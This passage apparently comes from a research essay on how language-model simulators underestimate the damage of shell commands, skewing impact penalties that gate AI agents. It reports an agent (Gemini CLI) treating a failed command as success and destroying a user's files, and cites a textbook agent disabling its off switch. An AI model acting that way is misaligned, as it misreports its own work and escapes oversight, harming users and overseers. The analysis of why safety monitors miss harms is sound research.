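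Another language model did the grading, although it agreed with known or manually checked answers 97% of the time. A bigger reason for caution is that the team had repeatedly revised the simulator's prompts to remove failures it noticed, and ordinary code rather than the model caught the simplest invalid calls. Castellani and colleagues also call the skew favourable, because an invented error triggers a new attempt, while a false success would enter their training data unnoticed. The direction of a simulator's errors may depend a good deal on which errors its designers most wanted to avoid.

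### Reporting the likeliest outcome

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program running it picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the pick:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the model's original probability for token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token.

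Suppose one token decides whether the simulator describes a failure or a success, and the model gives failure a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 0.6 the two terms are

0.1^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.0215 and 0.9^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.839

and the chance of sampling the failure is 0.0215 / (0.0215 + 0.839), or about 2.5%. The model may have had exactly the right probability for failure, and three quarters of it has still disappeared.

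The same formula gives these chances for other starting probabilities:

| Model's probability of failure | Sampled at T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.6 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.7% | 19.6% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 62.4% | 66.3% | 100% |

Lowering the sampling temperature proportionally reduces the predicted frequency of rare failures the most. At a temperature of 0.6, a failure with a probability of 1% appears in about one prediction in 2,100 instead of one in 100. Sampling several predictions helps less at this temperature. If a failure has a probability of 10%, ten predictions include it at least once 65% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 22% of the time at 0.6.

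The bottom row of the table shows the opposite effect. Low temperature favours the outcome to which the model assigns the highest probability, so when that outcome is failure, the simulator will produce failure too often. Low temperature biases the simulator towards success only because most commands that people run do work.

The result also depends on the assumption that one token decides the outcome. Suppose the 10% is split equally among five error messages, each beginning with a different word. Each then has a 2% chance, and lowering the temperature to 0.6 reduces their total to about 0.9%. The reverse can happen with a command that lists a directory. If a successful listing could begin with any of eighteen file names at 5% each, while every failure begins with the same word at 10%, the same change in temperature raises the chance of failure to 15%. Deletions are closer to the first case,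 because a successful `rm` prints nothing and so has only one possible output.

The arithmetic is certain, but its practical importance depends on the temperature a designer chooses and on whether the model's probabilities are accurate before temperature scaling. A model that doesn't account for the empty path variable won't predict the wiped disk at any temperature.

A designer who leaves the temperature unchanged can still lose the unlikely outcomes by asking the simulator for a single plausible result. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with TRUSTEE, a system that trains agents to use software tools. They argue that the simulator doesn't have to reproduce the real world. An agent learning to look up the weather has to choose the right tool and pass it the right city and date, and it can learn this even if the simulated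 weather is wrong. That is sensible for teaching agents to use tools, but a typical result isn't much help for an impact penalty when most of the expected damage comes from an unlikely one.

### Silent commands

A successful `rm` prints nothing whether it removes one file or ten thousand. Databases can report almost as little. Deleting one customer from a PostgreSQL database with a cascade rule returns `DELETE 1`, even if it also deletes a thousand of that customer's orders, because the count covers only the rows that the command itself selected.

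*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a file called `report.txt`. Deleting the file may produce no informative output, but a later attempt to read it should produce an error. The simulator can't recover the deletion from the earlier output, so it has to infer the change when the command runs and keep track of it.

The difference is visible in their notation, slightly simplified here. A real environment works like this:

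(s′, o) ~ P(· | s, a)

From the state s and the action a it produces a new state s′ and an observation o, which is what the agent sees. An ordinary simulator produces only an observation:

o ~ p(· | d, h, a)

The simulator receives a description of the environment, d, and the history of earlier actions and observations, h, but it neither receives nor outputs the environment's state. Two machines with the same description and history can hold very different files, and the simulator has to give the same prediction for both.

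If a developer trains or grades a simulator on observations alone, the simulator can therefore get the state wrong without penalty until a later command looks for a missing file. This may partly explain why models in EnvSimBench so often gave a correct reply alongside a wrong state.

People also mistake the absence of an error for a sign that all is well. The Steam user did this when his program worked and he saw no error about his files.

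`rm -f` also prints nothing when the file it names doesn't exist, so a simulator might record a deletion that never took place. Silent commands lead to understated impact only if the simulator assumes by default that whatever the output doesn't mention has stayed the same. The many additions that models omitted in EnvSimBench fit that explanation but don't prove it, since those models had the tool's source code and could have worked out the missing changes without the output.

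Long and colleagues built Trace2Env, a simulator that must propose a list of state changes with each observation and that keeps the accepted changes for later turns. It treats a fact with no entry as unknown, whereas a simpler design might assume that an unrecorded file doesn't exist. In two text games, actions that an agent chose in this simulator remained valid in the real game more often than actions chosen in an ordinary prompted simulator.

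This suggests that silent changes mislead simulators that don't track them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, however, because Trace2Env also consults a library of rules and examples drawn from recorded runs, which the ordinary simulator doesn't have in that form. Long and colleagues also limit the listed changes to kinds of state that the library declares. If no recorded run included a backup job, the simulator may have nowhere to note that one has stopped working.

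### Training text

Language models learn from text, and text about shell commands is a biased sample of what those commands do. Tutorials and manuals mostly show commands that work. Somebody explaining how to clear a cache gives the command and its expected result, and has no reason to describe what happens when the variable holding the cache's path is empty. A model trained on many such pages might learn to predict success.

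Bug reports and forums have the opposite bias, because people write about commands when they go wrong. Valve thought the Steam bug had hit only a handful of users, yet several technology sites covered it, and keyvin had to ask visitors to his bug report to stop posting memes. Users whose Steam script ran normally had little reason to write about it. Spectacular failures like this may well be more common in training text than in real use.

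This paragraph is speculative. The position of a failure in the text could matter as much as the number of failures. A reader of keyvin's report learns from the title that the files are gone before reaching the script. A model trained on pages like this could learn that disaster follows a complaint, yet still expect success from a command with no complaint before it, which is what a simulator's prompt usually contains. The same model might also recognise `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` as a famous mistake but miss the same mistake in a company's private script.

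The measurements provide little evidence that models expect success in general. The SynthTools simulator invented many more errors than it missed, and models in EnvSimBench also rejected some valid calls.

Training data can make a simulator expect success, though, as the unwarranted success messages from Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model showed. But they had removed every failed call from its training set, whereas text on the web still includes failures. To show that ordinary training text makes simulators optimistic, a researcher would need more than a count of tutorials and bug reports. They would have to compare the failure rates that models predict for particular commands with the actual rates, and then trace the difference to the text.

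### Visible goals

A command has the same effect on a given machine whatever the reason for running it. If s is the complete state, a is the command and g is the user's goal, then

p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a)

If a simulator has the complete state, changing only the goal should not change its prediction. If the state is incomplete, a different prediction may be justified, because the goal can be evidence about hidden facts. For example, someone who asks an agent to clear a cache probably has a cache, and a simulator may reasonably take that into account. But it may also wrongly treat the request as evidence that clearing the cache will go well.

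Tang and colleagues deliberately give their simulator the user's goal. In TRUSTEE, one language model generates the task, simulates the user and the tools, and grades the agent. The agent receives only the user's first message, which may be vague, while the tool simulator also receives a statement of what the user ultimately wants. Tang and colleagues think the agent can learn because the environment has information that the agent lacks.

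The published prompt tells the tool simulator to check first that the call is properly formatted, names an existing tool, and includes the required arguments with the right types and realistic values. If the call fails this check, the simulator returns an error message. Otherwise, it produces realistic output that is consistent with earlier steps and full of concrete detail, such as a proper report title instead of `file1.txt`. The four sample error messages cover a malformed call, an unknown tool, a missing recipient and an amount that isn't a number.

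These instructions don't mention valid calls that go wrong. A transfer can stop halfway, a disk can fill up, and a successful deletion can also remove the backups. The request for realistic output allows such results, because real tools produce them. But a model that follows the instructions and examples closely will return errors for invalid calls and ordinary results for valid ones.

Under the same prompt, the simulator also marks the agent's call 1, 0 or −1. The mark is for the call, not the simulated result, so it doesn't directly push the simulator towards inventing a good result. Even a valid call can receive −1 if it is irrelevant or "counterproductive for the goal".

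The standard for all these marks is still the user's goal. Take the agent that deletes old logs to free disk space. Its call is valid and advances the goal, so it deserves a 1 under these instructions, even if the logs were the only record of last week's crash. By default TRUSTEE doesn't train on this mark anyway. It uses a separate mark for the whole conversation, based on up to five criteria:

- Whether the agent met the user's intent
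- Whether it used the expected tools correctly
- Whether it avoided inventing facts
- Whether it avoided unnecessary or wrong steps
- Whether it was concise and efficient

Side effects aren't on the list, although a careful grader might count a harmful call as a wrong step.

When Tang and colleagues hid the user's intent from the simulated environment, the trained agent's score on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use fell from 46.38 to 43.00, and its scores on two sets of single-turn tasks fell by just over one point each. These scores measure the agent's performance after training, not whether hiding the intent made the simulator's predictions of tool results more or less accurate. The team also hid the intent from the simulated user and the grader in the same experiment, and either change could have hurt the training.

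A direct test would give a simulator the same machine and command several times and change only the stated goal. For the log deletion, the goal might be to free disk space in one prompt, to check whether the monitoring system detects missing logs in another, and be left out of a third. If the simulator has the whole relevant state and lists fewer lost files under the first goal, the goal is distorting its predictions. The test would also show whether a designer could fix the problem by leaving the goal out.

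Not all simulators share the gap in TRUSTEE's prompt. Castellani and colleagues tested calls that have the right form but must fail because of the current data, such as an operation on a record that doesn't exist. Their simulator first checks a call against the state of the task, so a booking tool can report that a flight is full. This check covers refused calls, which leave the world unchanged, but it doesn't cover what else a successful call might have altered.

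### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had destroyed his files after treating a failure as a success. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, relaying a Mashable report, describes him as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who isn't a developer and was experimenting with AI coding.

The fullest account of the events comes from the news site Winbuzzer, in a copy held by the AI Incident Database. Gupta asked the agent to rename a directory and move its contents into a new subdirectory. The agent correctly said it couldn't rename the directory it was working in, and suggested creating a new directory and moving the files there. The `mkdir` command it ran to create the new directory failed, but the agent carried on as if the directory existed.

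According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the moves that followed allegedly overwrote all but one of the files, and attempts to undo the damage failed. Such overwriting is plausible because some move commands, when the destination doesn't exist, treat its name as a new name for the file. The first file takes that name, the second replaces the first, and so on until only the last one is left. Each of these moves can finish without an error.

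A simulator could make the same mistake before any command had run. If it predicted that `mkdir` would succeed, it would probably then predict a new directory with every file safely inside, and an impact penalty based on that prediction would be close to zero.

But the reported mistake was an agent's false belief about something it had already done, and the agent could have checked the real directory. No one measured a simulator's predictions, so the case can't show how often simulators make this error. Incidents are also a skewed sample, because an agent that wrongly believes `mkdir` has failed will usually just try again, lose nothing and never appear in an incident database.

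## How a missing outcome changes the penalty

When a simulator gives a failure too little probability, the effect on the penalty depends on what the failure would have done. Suppose an action can end in only two ways. With probability 1 − p it works as intended, and the resulting state has penalty d_g (g for good). With probability p it fails, and the resulting state has penalty d_f. The expected penalty is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

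true expected penalty = (1 − p) · d_g + p · d_f

The simulator gives the failure a probability of q instead of p. If it describes both end states correctly, the designer computes

simulated expected penalty = (1 − q) · d_g + q · d_f

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

shortfall = (p − q) · (d_f − d_g)

The first factor is positive if the simulator is optimistic, and the second is positive if failure does more damage than success. Optimism therefore makes the score too low only if failure does more damage, and makes it too high if failure does less.

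This problem doesn't arise when a designer penalizes an agent after it acts in a real environment. Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty for the state the agent reaches, so nobody has to know p. An agent that repeats a risky action many times receives the penalty d_f each time it fails, and its average penalty approaches the true expected value. But a designer who needs the score before the command runs has only the simulator's q.

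### The clean-up command

Take the script that clears a cache with `rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR/"*`, and suppose the following numbers. If the variable holds the right path, the script deletes a cache that other programs will rebuild, and d_g is 0.01. If the variable is empty, the script deletes most of the user's files, and d_f is 0.6. An earlier step fails to set the variable one time in twenty, so p is 0.05. The true expected penalty is

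0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0395

If the simulator assigns success a probability of 1, then q = 0 and the designer computes a penalty of 0.01. The true penalty is 0.0395, so the simulated penalty is too low by 0.05 × 0.59 = 0.0295, or about three quarters of the true value. If the agent may run any command with a penalty below 0.03, it can run this one, which the true penalty would have blocked.

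This can happen even when the simulator gives failure some probability, because the score passes 0.03 only if q is above about 3.4%. Even a simulator with exactly the right probability can fall below that threshold because of its temperature setting. If one token decides the outcome and the temperature is 0.6, a failure with a 5% probability appears in only about 0.7% of predictions, and the average score is about 0.014.

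The example also depends on p being fairly large. If the variable were empty on only one machine in a thousand, the expected penalty would be 0.0106, and the command would pass even with a perfect simulator. The relative reachability penalty can't exceed 1, so an outcome with a probability of 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to the expected penalty, however terrible it is. Optimism about failure changes the decision here only if the true probability is above 3.4%. Below that, the problem is that the check compares an average penalty with a threshold.

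The attainable-utility penalty behaves in much the same way. Suppose the designer uses two auxiliary goals, with these values:

| | After doing nothing | After success | After failure | Average after the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Goal 2 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.7555 |

The last column weights success by 0.95 and failure by 0.05. Comparing it with the first column gives a true penalty of 0.045 + 0.0445 = 0.0895. A simulator that predicts only success gives a penalty of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, about a ninth of the true one. Dividing both by the scale, 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, gives 0.053 and 0.006, and the ratio stays the same.

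The shortfall formula gives the same answer. The penalty for failure alone is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 and the penalty for success alone is 0.01, so the shortfall is 0.05 × 1.59 = 0.0795. The formula is exact here because neither outcome helps either goal. It isn't always exact for attainable utility, because an outcome that helps a goal can offset one that harms it.

### Failures that change nothing

Many commands fail harmlessly. Suppose an agent proposes a deletion that has a penalty of 0.2 if it works, and the system refuses it 30% of the time because the agent lacks permission. A refusal changes nothing, so d_f is 0 and the true expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A simulator that assigns success a probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0.2, which is 0.06 too high.

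Some of the optimism measured in simulators may overstate an action's impact. For example, some errors in the Qwen Team's checks, such as writing to a read-only path, leave the disk unchanged, so a simulator that predicts success predicts a change that never happens. The exit-status results in *False Prophets* don't show whether failed runs did more or less damage than successful ones. Neither finding is enough to show that impact scores are too low.

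Pessimism has the opposite effects:

| | Failure does more damage than success | Failure does less damage than success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator gives failure too little probability | Score too low | Score too high |
| Simulator gives failure too much probability | Score too high | Score too low |

The bottom right cell matters because simulators do predict refusals that wouldn't happen, as Castellani and colleagues' simulator did. If a deletion with a penalty of 0.2 always works, but a simulator gives a refusal a probability of 15%, the score is 0.17 instead of 0.2. Overestimating the chance of a refusal therefore leads the designer to underestimate the deletion's impact.

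A real command can fail in several ways, and d_f is then the average over all of them. Suppose the same deletion works 70% of the time, the system refuses it 25% of the time, and 5% of the time it stops halfway and leaves a damaged database with a penalty of 0.8. The true expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.18

A simulator that predicts success every time gives a score of 0.2, which is still too high because the average failure does less damage than success, even though one failure in six is a disaster. Disasters would have to make up more than a quarter of failures before always predicting success made the score too low.

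A simulator might instead predict the refusals and miss only the disasters. The penalty would then be 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which is too low. This pattern seems plausible because a refusal often follows from facts that a prompt can contain. The models in EnvSimBench handled refused calls well, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for commands that do damage before they fail.

With any number of outcomes, the shortfall is

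Σ_i (p_i − q_i) · d_i

where p_i is the true probability of outcome i, q_i is the simulator's probability and d_i is the penalty. A designer would therefore want to know which outcomes a simulator underrates as well as how often it is wrong about success.

### Side effects of a successful command

So far the simulator has described each end state correctly and erred only about the probabilities. But the deletion at PocketOS succeeded, and the backups went with it. To cover such cases, let e_g be the penalty that the designer computes from the simulator's description of success, while d_g remains the true penalty for success. If the description of failure is still correct, the shortfall becomes

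(p − q) · (d_f − d_g) + (1 − q) · (d_g − e_g)

The second term is the penalty for what the simulator left out of the successful outcome. Its weight, 1 − q, is close to 1 for most commands because the simulator assigns them a high probability of success.

Suppose the cache directory also holds user-uploaded photographs that the server has not yet copied elsewhere. A successful clean-up deletes them, so its true penalty is 0.05 rather than 0.01. The true expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0775. If the simulator predicts certain success and omits the photographs, the designer still calculates a penalty of 0.01. Of the 0.0675 shortfall, 0.04 comes from the photographs and 0.0275 from the missing failure. Losing the photographs is less severe than wiping the disk, but it adds more to the shortfall because it happens every time the command works.

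The omissions that EnvSimBench measures are therefore more relevant to the thesis than missed errors. However, leaving out an added record, such as a log entry, may have little effect on what anyone can do later.

Leaving out a loss can't raise the relative reachability penalty, because no term in the sum goes up if every state is at least as reachable from the predicted state as from the real one. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result for attainable utility when the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present. If an action only removes long-run situations that the agent could have ended up in after doing nothing, removing more of them can't lower the penalty, averaged over a broad range of goals. A simulator that leaves out some of those losses therefore gives a penalty that is too low or at best correct.

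The theorem doesn't cover actions that also open up new options. In the log-deletion example, freeing disk space raised the chance of installing a large update from 0.6 to 1.0. Suppose the deletion also damages the package manager and brings that chance back down to 0.6. The true change for this goal is zero, but a simulator that misses the damage gives a change of 0.4, which raises the attainable-utility penalty.

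Other omissions hardly change the penalty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* also shows that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the value of a goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most 1. At a discount factor of 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, those values can be as high as 250. So if a simulator puts a file in the wrong folder and one command would move it back, the error shifts a goal's contribution to the penalty by at most 0.4% of its range.

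### Cascades

Deleting something often breaks other things that depend on it. Krakovna and colleagues use a small example to show how relative reachability adds up such losses. A room contains two vases, and the agent can break either one. There are four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the first state the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so with γ set to 1 the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

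If the agent breaks both vases, three of the four states are out of reach and the penalty is 0.75. The same reasoning extends to any number of items that an agent can destroy independently but can't restore. Each further loss halves the number of states that remain reachable, so losing k items gives a penalty of

1 − 1/2^k

Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file, which permanently breaks a link, a web service and a nightly backup job. The simulator reports only the missing file, so the designer calculates a penalty of 0.5. Counting all four losses, the true penalty is about 0.94.

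A designer who can't list all the states has to use a sample of goals, and the choice of goals changes the arithmetic. The simplest choice is one goal for each item, such as keeping the web service running. If there are ten items in all, the two methods compare as follows:

| Items lost | Average over all states | One goal for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
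| 4 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

When the designer averages over all states, the first irreversible loss adds the most to the penalty. If the simulator misses the only such loss, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0. If it reports one loss and misses nine others, the penalty is still half its true value, which would probably be enough to stop the command if the threshold were around 0.03. When the designer instead uses one goal for each item, each missed loss lowers the penalty by the same amount, so reporting one loss out of ten gives a tenth of the true penalty.

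Some goals need several items at once. If a goal needs both the configuration file and the web service, losing the file already makes it impossible, so omitting the loss of the service makes no difference to that goal. The shortfall from a cascade therefore depends on both which goals the designer samples and how many losses the simulator misses. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more. This would make the penalty more sensible, but it would also increase the shortfall when a simulator missed the loss of something with a large weight.

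### Late effects

Some of the damage in a cascade occurs hours after the command, so a comparison one step ahead can miss it even when the predictions are accurate. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, where the only auxiliary goal is staying on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next. A comparison with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default discount factor. Inaction rollouts correct this, but they require more predictions, and a simulator can omit the late effect from them.

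With the stepwise baseline, the designer may have only one chance to predict a late effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast made at that moment includes the wind. One step later, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away. The paper uses the example to show that the agent has no reason to close the door.

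The same example suggests that if a simulator's forecast at the first step leaves out the wind, the agent is never penalized for the broken vase. A shell agent might stop a nightly backup job to speed up a disk, while its simulator predicts only the faster disk. By the next step, the stopped job is part of the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for the missed backups then either.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring from a world in which the agent never acted, so that the penalty would still count the vase after it broke. A monitor that missed the damage at first could also detect it later by comparing the real damage with the older baseline. This baseline brings back the incentive for an agent to undo its own work, though Krakovna and colleagues argue that a well-chosen task reward can remove that incentive.

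### The prediction for doing nothing

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent has to use the same imperfect world model to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it. Errors in predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing can therefore also raise or lower the penalty.

Suppose a server's disk is nearly full, and the database may stop saving orders overnight if the agent does nothing. The real chance of keeping tonight's orders is 0.6 after doing nothing and 0.5 after a risky clean-up, so the loss is 0.1. The simulator predicts the clean-up correctly but leaves out the filling disk, so it puts the chance after doing nothing at 0.9, and the calculated loss rises to 0.4. Under relative reachability, overestimating what remains reachable after inaction can only raise the penalty or leave it unchanged, because the error only increases the R(b; x) terms, which enter the formula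 with a positive sign.

Attainable utility also counts gains, so overrating inaction can instead shrink the measured change. If a careful clean-up would raise the chance of keeping the orders to 0.95, the true change is 0.35. With the simulator's 0.9 for inaction, the measured change is only 0.05. Overrating inaction also increases the scale by which Turner and colleagues divide, which lowers every action's score.

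If the simulator makes the same mistake about both branches, the errors can cancel. Suppose the disk with the old configuration files failed last week, but the simulator's input doesn't mention it. The simulator puts the chance of restoring an old configuration at 0.9 after both the action and inaction. The right figure is 0.2 for both, so the difference is zero either way. A simulator can therefore be quite wrong about a machine and still give the right penalty, as long as the action doesn't affect what it is wrong about. If the agent is about to delete files that only the failed disk could restore, the errors no longer cancel, because the simulator wrongly predicts that the files can be recovered.

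Naiff and Goel consider overestimating impact safer than underestimating it, since an overestimate restricts the agent more than necessary but doesn't allow damage. That seems right for a single command. But a designer whose agent keeps stopping for no reason over many commands will be tempted to raise the threshold.

### Chance events

Some events are equally likely whatever the agent does. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want to measure the agent's effect against what would have happened on that occasion, whether the vase fell or not, rather than against an average of the two outcomes.

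The difference matters when a designer samples predictions. Suppose the simulator correctly gives a server a 10% chance of crashing overnight, with or without the agent's action. If the designer samples one prediction for the action and another for inaction, then in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of pairs, the server crashes only in the action branch. A penalty on losses counts those crashes against the agent, although it didn't cause them. A penalty on all changes also counts the 9% of pairs in which the server crashes only in the inaction branch.

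Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing the two branches under the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, but say it is unclear how to do this outside simulated environments. Even in a language-model simulator, reusing the seed doesn't solve the problem. The two prompts differ, so the same random numbers can pick different words and produce a crash in one branch only. The designer would have to decide whether the crash happens and write that into both prompts.

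### Random errors

Even if a simulator has no bias in either direction, random errors can raise the penalty. Suppose an action has no effect on some goal, and the designer estimates the goal's value once after the action and once after inaction. The two estimates will differ by chance. If the difference follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, positive and negative differences balance out, but their average absolute size is

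σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

A penalty on losses alone counts only half of this, about 0.4σ.

For example, if each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A completely harmless command then gets an average score of 0.056 per goal, almost twice the threshold of 0.03. Adding more goals doesn't remove the excess, because each absolute difference has the same average.

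Random errors have much less effect on the score of a command that really does damage, raising the average by less than 1% if the true change is twice σ. They therefore narrow the gap between harmless commands and slightly harmful ones. With the errors above, a true change of 0.04 gets an average score of 0.065, against 0.056 for no change. A designer who raises the threshold to let ordinary commands run will also let through many that the original threshold was meant to stop, so random errors can lead the designer to permit more damage even though they make scores too high.

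*On Avoiding Power-Seeking* includes a formula for how many randomly chosen auxiliary goals a designer needs. If normalized values lie between 0 and 1, about 185 goals are enough to put the penalty within 0.1 of its average over all goals with 95% probability, and about 18,400 are enough to put it within 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer goals could be enough in the gridworlds. The formula also assumes that the designer knows each goal's value exactly, so it doesn't account for errors in the simulator.

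The penalty can still reduce side effects when its auxiliary values are imperfect. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the attainable utility penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent can easily disturb patterns of living cells. They replaced the exact auxiliary values with estimates from a neural network. Depending on the task, the penalized agent caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as a similar agent without the penalty. Turner and colleagues speculate that a noisier auxiliary reward would make the penalty less meaningful, but they did not measure how much the noise contributed to the penalty.

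This result is only partly reassuring about language-model simulators. The network learned its estimates by playing the actual game, so bad outcomes appeared in its training at their true rate. That may not hold for a language model that predicts the results of shell commands, and its errors may be biased in one direction.

### Outcomes that cancel

A designer who uses attainable utility must also decide whether to take the absolute value before or after averaging over outcomes. In Turner and colleagues' formula, Q_i(s, a) is an average over everything that might follow the action. The formula compares only that average with inaction, so a gain in one outcome can cancel a loss in another.

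Suppose an agent proposes to change a database setting, and one auxiliary goal is to answer customers' queries quickly. The goal is worth 0.5 after doing nothing. The change works 90% of the time and raises this to 0.55. The other 10% of the time it corrupts the database, and the value falls to 0.05. The average after the change is

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

which is exactly the value of doing nothing. The penalty is zero, although one attempt in ten nearly destroys the goal. A perfect simulator would give the same zero.

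If the designer instead takes the absolute change in each outcome and then averages, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking* proves that this method never gives a lower penalty than the first. The two penalties are equal if every outcome changes a given goal in the same direction, as with the clean-up command.

An optimistic simulator that predicts only success gives 0.05 by either method, which is too high by the first and too low by the second. So whether the simulator has understated the impact depends partly on which formula the designer treats as correct. The second seems better suited to irreversible damage, because a change that usually works does just as much damage when it does corrupt the database. It also makes the shortfall formula exact if the state after doing nothing is certain. But the chance events and random errors described above affect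 it more, because it doesn't average them out before taking the absolute value.

### Repeated sampling

An obvious response to a missing outcome is to run the simulator several times. If it gives a failure a probability of q, then n independent predictions all miss the failure with probability

(1 − q)^n

If a failure has a 5% chance of appearing in each prediction, ten predictions will miss it 60% of the time, and a designer needs 59 predictions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the failure has a 1% chance of appearing, ten predictions will miss it 90% of the time, and the designer needs 299 for the same 95% chance.

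If the simulator in the clean-up example correctly gives failure a 5% chance, 60% of batches of ten predictions will show only ordinary clean-ups. The score is then 0.01, and the agent runs the command. If exactly one prediction in the batch shows the wiped disk, the score is 0.069 and the agent stops. The average score over many batches is 0.0395, which is correct. But the agent decides from a single batch, and more often than not that batch's score is too low.

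More predictions solve this problem if the simulator's probability is right. If the simulator gives failure only a 1% chance when the real chance is 5%, they make the decision worse. The score passes 0.03 only if more than 3.4% of the predictions show failure, which means at least one in a batch of 10, four in a batch of 100, or 34 in a batch of 1,000. The chance that the threshold stops the command is then:

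| Predictions in the batch | Simulator gives failure 5% | Simulator gives failure 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 74% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | practically 0% |

In the right-hand column, a small batch sometimes stops the command because a single predicted failure counts for a tenth of the score. In larger batches, the share of failures settles near the simulator's own rate of 1%, and the score settles near 0.016. Running a hundred times as many predictions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error in the simulator's failure rate.

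## How assumed recovery hides irreversibility

A simulator can correctly predict that files will be deleted and still produce a low penalty if it also predicts that somebody could restore them. Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could do after the action, and an agent that can restore a backup has lost very little. To estimate how easily the agent could get the files back, the designer has the simulator play out a recovery, such as looking for a backup and copying it back. The shortfall formula treated the penalty for each correctly described outcome as known. When the simulator wrongly assumes that recovery would work, that penalty is too low, and so is the score, even if the simulator describes every outcome and gives it the right probability.

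### A recovery in five steps

Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database, and getting it back takes five steps:

1. Find a backup made before the deletion.
2. Get permission to read it.
3. Copy it back to the server.
4. Rebuild the search index and restart the services that use the database.
5. Check that the records are complete.

Assume that each step really succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, and that the simulator puts this at 97%. The chances of a full recovery are then

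0.8^5 ≈ 0.33 and 0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

If the agent does nothing, the database is still there and its reachability is 1. With γ set to 1, the deletion therefore costs 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 in reality and 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 in simulation. (This is the loss for one state, which the full penalty averages with the others.)

The error from assuming recovery doesn't cancel when the outcomes of acting and doing nothing are subtracted, because it affects only the outcome of acting. If the agent does nothing, the database is still there and the simulator has no recovery to assume.

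With the same two success rates, the length of the recovery changes the figures like this:

| Steps in the recovery | Real chance | Simulated chance | Real loss | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The gap is widest at about ten steps. Beyond that, even the optimistic simulator starts to predict that something will go wrong.

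A simulator can be too optimistic about a recovery even when it judges every step correctly. Suppose a recovery has five steps that must all succeed, and the simulator correctly gives each an 80% chance. The real recovery then fails about two times out of three. If one token decides each result and the temperature is 0.6, each step succeeds in 91% of predictions and the whole recovery in 62%, so the expected loss is 0.38 if a failed recovery counts as a loss of 1. At a temperature of 0, every step succeeds and the predicted loss is zero. Low temperature exaggerates success here because it favors the likelier result at each step, and each step is likely to work even though the recovery as a whole is likely to fail.

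Multiplying the five figures is right only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. If 80% is instead the average success rate for each step across many companies, the real chance of recovery could be well above 0.33, since a company that keeps good backups has probably also practised restoring them.

A second, independent backup with the same chances would reduce the real loss to 0.67², or about 0.45, because both recoveries would have to fail. The simulated loss would fall to 0.14², or about 0.02. But if the simulator has no information about the second backup, it leaves out a real way to recover the data, which raises the penalty.

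### Attainable utility near its maximum

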